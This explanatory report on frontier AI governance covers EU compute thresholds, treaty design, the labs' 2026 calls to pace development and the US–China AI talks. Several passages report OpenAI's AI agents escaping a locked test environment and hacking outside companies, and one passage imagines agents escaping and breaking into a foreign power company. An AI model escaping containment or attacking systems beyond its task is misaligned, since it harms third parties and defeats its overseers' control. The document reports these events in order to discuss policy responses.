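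A developer can estimate the total computation needed to train a model before training starts. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each weight in the model and each token of training text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold.

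A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission, the developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite the computation used, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

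### Why legislators chose computation

The legislators gave their reasons in a passage of the Act's preamble, reprinted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's web page *Recital 111*. They accepted that a model's full abilities may become clear only after its release. A rule that applies before release therefore has to rely on something that can be measured earlier, and they called training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

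Computation has practical advantages too. Large training runs need months of planning and reserved machines, so a developer knows in advance whether it will pass the threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost of a run of that size at tens of millions of euros, so most universities and small companies fell outside the rule without having to prove anything. Inspectors could also check computation more easily than a model's abilities.

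*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that testing a model's abilities directly is best, but accepts that a computing threshold could give companies legal certainty in the near term.

The legislators did not expect 10^25 to last. The preamble calls it an "initial threshold" and asks for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve.

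### How far the largest models have moved past it

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. Suppose that the largest training run at the time was exactly at the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and that the largest runs then grew fourfold every year. They would be four times the threshold after one year, 16 times after two and 64 times after three.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates in *Trends in AI* that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would go from the EU's threshold to 125 times the threshold in three years. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year, so the three-year figure could be anywhere from 64 to 216 times.

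The largest training run that Epoch AI has been able to estimate is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the threshold. Developers rarely publish these totals, so the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger. Growth could slow after 2027, because Epoch AI expects training runs to last about nine months by then, and longer runs make little economic sense. A new threshold would then stay relevant for longer, but the present one would still be far below the largest runs.

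As the largest training runs grow, more ordinary models also pass the fixed threshold. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 floating-point operations has 33 entries through mid-2025, and the institute could not rule out 22 others. Many of the entries are rough estimates. When a developer published too little, the institute often inferred the computation from the model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known cases.

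The number is certainly higher now. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a total of between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would not keep the number of models above it low for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. The first such model had come out three months before the forecast was published in May 2025.

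The Commission has few people to examine the models. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the unit stayed that size, the forecast for 2028 would mean three to eight models per person, many of them long out of date.

### How a smaller training run can produce a capable model

The threshold can also miss models that deserve attention. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, even if the stronger model was far above it. The preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but it does not mention the computation used to train the model that generated it.

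Longer reasoning also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Many current models work through a problem at length before answering, and often do better with more time or several attempts, but Article 51 counts only the computation used in training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below the 10^25 threshold. It also declined to infer reasoning models' training compute from their test scores, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold.

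Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take an eighth of that in 2026, well below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar has also risen, by 49% a year since 2023, so a run that cost €30 million then would cost about €9 million three years later. If algorithms also improved at the assumed rate, the same ability would cost a little over €1 million.

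As early as February 2025, the LexisNexis legal news summary *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) warned that distillation, greater efficiency and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) were undermining the threshold.

The Commission also uses compute to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. Its guidelines set the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. Retraining a model to be better at breaking into computers would usually take far less.

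The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is a partial answer. It can consider a model's tested abilities, its number of users and the tools it can operate. But the developer of such a model has no duty to notify anyone about systemic risk, so officials have to find the model and gather the evidence themselves. They could do this for a widely used commercial model, but it would be harder for one that a small group had just published online.

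Raising the threshold would free the Commission from examining many ordinary models, but it would also leave more of the small, capable ones outside.

### Why the number has not changed

The Commission must by law amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers granted by the EU's legislature. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from each member state and adopts the act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training runs would grow by a factor of about 1.5 in three months and 2.2 in six, so the procedure is fast enough to be useful.

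The slow part of revising the threshold has been deciding to start. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to one. Its hesitation is understandable, since raising the threshold to 10^26 would give only about 17 months before the largest runs had grown tenfold again.

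Legislators could instead tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at 10% of its size. Epoch AI's central forecast is that only 11 notable models would meet that threshold in 2030. The rule would cover a manageable number of models without anyone having to set a new figure every year or two.

A moving threshold measures a model's risk relative to other models, but a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent does not become safer because a competitor trains one ten times as large. The Commission holds that the list of risky models may change partly because society adapts. That is reasonable for some abilities, such as finding flaws in software, because defenders can use the same models to repair those flaws, but it is much less convincing for chemical weapons.

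### Why "illegal access" has lasted

The Budapest Convention avoids this problem because it defines offences by what a person does rather than by the computer's technical specifications. Intentionally accessing a computer without right is the same offence however fast the computer is.

An offence limited to powerful computers would have gone out of date within a few years. In the 1990s, American rules restricted exports of computers above a set performance level, to keep supercomputers from foreign militaries. By 1999 an ordinary desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, exceeded that level, and the US government then had to raise it.

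A rule on dangerous models cannot simply copy the wording of "illegal access", because a model that could help with an attack has not yet harmed anyone, and there is no owner whose permission was missing. Legislators could forbid the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a nerve agent, and those words might last for decades. But someone would still have to find out before release whether a particular model gives such help, which takes a test and a pass mark that can both go out of date.

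One of the best-known tests of AI ability shows how quickly this can happen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives AI agents software tasks and compares the results with the time human experts need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

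The horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to the figures in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is roughly a sevenfold increase each year. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its tests had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. By October, several newer models still had no published time horizon, according to Metavert. The measurement is also least reliable for long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that there are few of these tasks and that researchers often guess how long a person would need instead of timing someone. A treaty that based its duties on this test in 2024 would already need a harder test.

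### How long treaties take

The Council of Europe's treaties usually take years to negotiate and then more time to enter into force. The last column of this table shows how many times METR's time horizon for AI agents would double between the start of talks and adoption, at the recent rate of one doubling every 129 days. This only compares speeds, since there were no measurements of AI agents in 1976.

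| Treaty | Talks began | Adopted | Entered into force | Start to adoption | Equivalent doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 | November 1976 | September 1980 | October 1985 | 3 years 10 months | 11 |
| Convention 108+ | January 2011 | May 2018 | Not yet | 7 years 4 months | 21 |
| Budapest Convention | April 1997 | November 2001 | July 2004 | 4 years 7 months | 13 |
| AI Convention | April 2022 | May 2024 | Not yet | 2 years 1 month | 6 |

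The AI Convention was the quickest to negotiate, but six doublings still mean tasks 64 times as long. Its drafters could accept this because they left out technical limits. If they had set a computing threshold equal to the largest training run when talks began, fivefold annual growth would have put the largest runs at about 29 times the threshold by adoption. By December 2026 the ratio would be about 1,800, with the treaty still not in force.

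A slow timetable did much less damage to the older treaties. Unauthorised access was as easy to recognise in 2004, when the Budapest Convention took effect, as in 1997.

### Framework conventions and protocols

States can shorten the first negotiation by leaving the hardest questions until later. In a framework convention, they agree on general duties and set up a body to continue the work, then add detailed rules in later treaties called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, propose a new framework convention for AI, separate from the Council of Europe's and open to all states.

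They argue that a single detailed treaty could lock today's understanding of AI into law for decades, because treaties are hard to amend. A framework would let governments begin with duties they can already accept and write specific rules once they know more. It could also keep the United States and its allies in the same system as China and the countries of the Global South, which might otherwise create competing treaties.

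Protocols are usually slow to take effect because each needs its own negotiation and ratifications. Villalobos and Maas count 11 years from the UN climate convention's entry into force to that of its Kyoto Protocol, and 22 years to that of the Paris Agreement. The two protocols they cite to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The ozone treaties were an exception, as the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after the Vienna Convention. Ozone-depleting chemicals had a few large producers who were developing substitutes, but it is hard to think of a substitute for a more capable AI model.

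Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid to limit the delay. Their convention would contain detailed duties wherever states already agree, list the protocols that states must negotiate, and perhaps set deadlines. The parties' regular conference could develop basic ways to check compliance without waiting for a protocol. Access to other members' markets could depend on meeting the treaty's standards.

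This would probably speed up the creation of institutions and settle the agenda for later talks. But governments could meet by the deadline and still not agree. The hybrid also needs ways to measure AI systems from the beginning. One of the bans that Villalobos and Maas suggest would cover highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning, and its drafters would have to define how advanced a system must be, and how far ahead it must be able to plan, for the ban to apply.

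### Annexes that change without ratification

A treaty can put its technical details in an annex that the parties may change without ratifying the treaty again. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans all toxic chemicals intended as weapons, and an annex contains separate lists of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. After the 2018 attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, the parties added Novichoks to the most tightly controlled list. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

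An AI treaty could use the same design. Its main text would describe the models that cause concern, and an annex would contain the computing threshold and approved tests. Updating an outdated figure would then no longer require waiting for dozens of ratifications, which can take longer than the negotiation itself. The AI Convention has no such mechanism.

An annex does not make the decision any easier, though. Governments accept automatic changes most readily when they regard them as technical. A figure that determines whether a country's leading company may train its next model is political, and that country would probably insist on a right to object or opt out. The EU has a central executive, which no worldwide treaty is likely to have, and a procedure that can change its threshold within months, yet the threshold is still 10^25.

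### Guidance notes

Guidance is the quickest of these methods because a committee can adopt it without changing the treaty, as the Budapest Convention's committee did for ransomware.

The AI Act does not set a computing threshold for which models count as general-purpose, so the Commission's guidelines also suggest an indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission can revise that figure itself, whereas changing the 10^25 threshold in the Act requires a delegated act. A treaty could similarly refer to "the most capable models" and let a committee publish the current figure.

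Guidance does not bind anyone. The Commission accepts that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but companies in the EU at least face a regulator that will act on its own guidelines. Most treaty committees have no power to enforce theirs. If a committee lowered the computing threshold to cover a new generation of efficient models, a government that wanted to spare its developers could keep using the old threshold and argue that it was still complying with the treaty.

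## The 2026 calls to slow frontier development: a few companies as the regulated parties

During 2026, employees and executives of the leading AI companies began asking governments to help slow their industry. A law that did this would bind very few organisations. A treaty on frontier AI might therefore depend on how half a dozen companies behave, whereas Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention cover so many people and businesses that neither depends on any one of them.

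### From the employees' letter to the November essay

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the calls to a series of disclosures. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause development and said Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

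A week later, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

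Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the letter and went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies should slow down now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and because the Hugging Face incident suggested that a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

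Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the call within hours, but Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia dissented, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, replied that companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He opposed a system of official approvals and preferred to discipline developers through product liability, which makes a company pay for harm its products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

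At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

On 30 November Amodei published an outline of binding legislation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

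### What Amodei's plan would require

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a US law. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to:

- assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
- submit models to testing by the government or licensed outside firms, which could block both releases and internal training;
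- give outside evaluators inside the company the kind of access that employees have;
- wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one, perhaps for 60 to 90 days;
- hold back from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have kept up.

Much of this concerns what happens inside a company before it releases anything. The AI Convention largely exempts research and development at that stage.

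Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to secure its models against theft and improve their alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the proposed law, would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the danger. The real slowdown would be smaller in both cases, because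 a company could continue the same research with its staff and older models.

### How concentrated frontier development is

Nobody keeps an official register of frontier developers. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the signatories of the White House accord as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All six are American, and Nvidia mainly supplies chips. A worldwide list would add Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and perhaps Mistral in France. The total might be from four to about twenty, depending on how far behind the leaders a company can be and still count.

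Computing capacity is concentrated in the same two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset in March 2025, and China 15%. Companies owned 80% of the dataset's total performance, up from 40% in 2019. These shares are uncertain because the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of world capacity and owners do not always announce their machines. They also do not show who trains models on these computers. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its capacity from larger companies.

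The older treaties cover far more people and organisations. The European Union has more than 30 million businesses, and nearly all of them hold personal data about customers or staff. If one shop ignores the rules, only its customers lose some protection. The Budapest Convention applies to anyone who commits one of its offences, so nobody can know in advance how many people that will be. Its parties can fail to catch most offenders and still reduce crime, as the fall in denial-of-service attacks suggests.

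Suppose six companies must each wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and one of them secretly does not. Five-sixths compliance would be an excellent result for a privacy law. But Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the sixth company could take the lead, and the others would have a strong reason to stop waiting too.

### Why a few developers are easier to regulate

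A regulator can easily find all the American frontier developers, because they have offices, thousands of employees and enormous data centres. There are few enough of them that their chief executives can meet around one table at the White House. A unit of 36 people, the size of the European Commission's, could assign six to each signatory of the accord, whereas no data-protection authority has enough staff to do anything similar for shops.

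A small group can also agree on common practices more easily than a large one, and its members can see when a competitor falls behind. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He is an interested party, but the approach he describes would make little sense in an industry with many employers.

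Sacks's point about permission is partly right. Anthropic delayed its own training without asking anyone, and its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, Parekh notes. But one morning's share price is weak evidence that slowing down costs a company little, and one company's delay does not slow its rivals. Competitors also risk breaking competition law if they agree to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

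Liability also cannot easily replace rules that apply before release. It gives companies a reason to be careful, but a catastrophe could cost far more than a company is able to pay. Amodei wants both liability and pre-release rules, and would not let compliance with the new law protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on this point but considers Anthropic's overall safety standard woefully inadequate.

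### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Amodei acknowledged in September that when Anthropic calls for regulation, critics accuse the company of regulatory capture. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

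The companies are drafting proposals for their own regulation. In June 2026, when Washington was looking for a federal approach, one frontier developer offered a complete framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The framework would copy several state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. Anthropic published its own framework (2026) the same month.

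Readers have reason to be suspicious of Amodei's plan because a waiting period for everyone tends to preserve the existing order. The September essay says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead at the time.

A company seeking protection would not be expected to ask for most of the plan's other features. Amodei would let outsiders block Anthropic's own models, leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and exempt companies that are far from the frontier. Some bills contain a similar exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, but smaller firms dispute that this spares them the burden, Lawfare reports. Their costs could still rise if, for instance, large customers demanded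 the same paperwork from every supplier. The charge is therefore a plausible warning about how the law might turn out, but a weak description of what Amodei has proposed.

Regulatory capture could happen even if everyone involved were sincere. The developers employ many of the people who understand these models best, and only they have full access to their unreleased models. A regulator that needs their staff to explain a test result will find it hard to overrule them. Companies could also look for a lenient evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework would counter this with a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

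Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. That was a good objection to the voluntary arrangement in the September essay. The November plan largely addresses it, since testers would have legal power to stop a release or a training run, but Congress has not passed any of the plan.

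### What one or two home states can block

A treaty may not reach a company whose home country has not joined it, even if the company is easy to find. The Budapest Convention reduced attacks on its members even though China, India and Russia did not join. But a treaty on frontier training that the United States did not join would leave out all six companies that signed the accord. Other countries' rules on sales would not cover models that a company used only internally.

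American AI legislation had largely stalled by November, and Trump was dismissing calls for regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but the president could veto it.

The home state's interests could also change what the companies are willing to accept. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would use up that lead if each delayed American companies by its full length. A government that considered this lead vital to its security would have good reason to shorten the waits or exempt its own companies, unless China accepted similar limits.

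Because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, those two governments could bind most of the industry without waiting for dozens of ratifications. Either could also make an agreement among all the other states nearly worthless by staying out. No government has had that much power over Convention 108.

### Open weights and cheaper training

The case for regulating a few developers depends on dangerous abilities staying with those developers. Amodei's November essay itself refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

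As the largest training runs grow, fewer organisations can afford to compete at the frontier, but any fixed level of capability becomes cheaper to reach over time. If only three companies could train a model capable of helping someone make a nerve agent this year, fifty might be able to in a few years. Anthropic's June framework allows for this. It proposes reviewing its criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing computing thresholds with capability tests. These changes would keep the definition of a regulated developer up to date, but regulators would have more developers to oversee.

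Open weights can spread an ability much faster, because people who download a model do not have to train it. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall, on average. At that rate, if frontier developers kept a dangerous model private, anyone could download a comparable one about three months later.

The rule would still have given defenders some time to repair software or improve screening for dangerous biological orders. The delay might last more than three months if followers depend on leaders. Some open-weight developers train their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones, so a delay at the frontier could delay them too. Anthropic wants a crackdown on large-scale copying of this kind but says it has never advocated banning open-weight models, as Willison reports.

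The publishers of the most capable open-weight models are fairly few and easy to find. A government can require a publisher in its territory to test a model before release. After release, it has to enforce its rules against everyone who has a copy, which is much like policing computer crime under the Budapest Convention. Rules for a handful of companies can therefore work when an ability first appears, but they are not enough on their own once it has spread.

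### The comparison with service providers

Defenders of the Budapest model can object that cybercrime enforcement also came to depend on a few companies. Suppose someone in Brazil receives blackmail threats from an account with an American email provider. The Brazilian police may need the provider's records to identify the sender, and the provider may be one of a handful that hold such records for most of the world. In 2018 the European Commission estimated that more than half of all criminal investigations in the EU involved a cross-border request for electronic evidence.

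The providers' home state had considerable power here too. American law generally forbids providers from giving the contents of messages directly to foreign police, who must usually go through mutual legal assistance. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which allows the US government to make agreements that let approved countries request data directly from American providers. The United Kingdom and Australia have made such agreements. A protocol to the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2022, also provides for direct requests for subscriber details.

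This history is encouraging for an AI treaty in one respect. Governments adapted a system built on requests between states when a few private companies held much of what governments needed, and the companies' home state agreed to share access on its own conditions.

But the email provider holds evidence about somebody else. It did not send the threats and has little to lose if the police catch the person who did. Handing over the records takes some staff time, and the provider may resist to protect its customers' privacy, but its main business can continue either way. If it refuses, that investigation may fail, but the police can still turn to bank records, a seized phone or a witness, and other investigations continue.

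An AI developer is sometimes in the same position. When Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in 2025, it held evidence about its customers and could close their accounts. Cybercrime treaties are a good model for that situation, and a treaty could give investigators similar access to developers' logs.

The cybercrime-treaty model does not fit the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attacks. OpenAI was therefore both the source of the harm and the holder of much of the evidence. It did disclose the incident, and METR later published an investigation. Another company might keep quiet, because a full account could delay its next model or expose it to lawsuits. Police usually trust the records they request from an email provider, but a regulator that wants to know whether a developer trained a model safely has to ask the developer itself, which has the most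 to lose from the answer.

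## The US–China talks of 2026: agreement between rivals

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, whose governments together could bind most frontier AI developers, met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and create a channel to warn each other about incidents. The US government says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has promised to slow its developers down or limit what they build.

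### The September summit in Washington

The two presidents agreed to start talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials expected the talks to give Washington some insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be any talks if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

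Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the first session in September, during trade negotiations in New York, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Afterwards Bessent said he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and non-state groups. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reports that Bessent also said AI laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. If companies decide the pace of development, Washington has little reason to negotiate over it with Beijing.

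Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

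Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House announcement that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua, China's state news agency, still calls it artificial intelligence.

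### What Bessent expected from the November talks

Bessent described the plans for November in a speech in New York on the 10th. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

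An incident channel could still be valuable. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and break into a Chinese electricity company. Engineers in China see an intrusion from American servers and may take it for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. But American officials would first have to learn of the escape, decide it was serious enough to report, and reach someone in Beijing who believed them.

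Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even when a line is well staffed, one side may refuse a call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

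### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

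Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions the next day. He gave two versions, both reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A warship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself might break the first rule but not the second.

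China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 agreement covers more, but the public evidence for it is mainly Bessent's account.

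The presidents therefore discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether their officials held the separate dialogue planned for that month. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, so the presidents' discussion in Shenzhen may have replaced it. Five days after that discussion, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still gave November as the date for the next round and reported no result.

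### Chips, distillation and supply chains

During the talks, each government tried to limit what the other could get. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's best, according to AsiaOne. China has restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, since 2025, and the Shenzhen meeting did not settle that dispute either.

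CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip restrictions to test the improvement in relations. The United States has also been organising its allies. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an agreement to make its members' supply of chips and critical minerals more secure. The members include Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not China.

Washington also accuses Chinese developers of copying American models. In a memo described in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the White House alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs.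 It is common and not in itself illegal, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

What the United States would risk by slowing down depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If so, a pause by American developers would slow their Chinese competitors too. But two people familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters that distillation was just one of several factors, in which case China could use an American pause to catch up or pull ahead.

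### Why each side is tempted to race

The choice between racing and restraint, such as a limit on training, can be a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs in the table are illustrative, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is the better reply whatever the other side does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

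Now suppose both governments come to believe that a lone racer could lose control of its own AI, with consequences for everyone. The payoff for racing alone then falls from 4 to 2.5. If China shows restraint, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and only 2.5 by racing, so it has no reason to break the agreement. The same is true for China, which makes mutual restraint stable.

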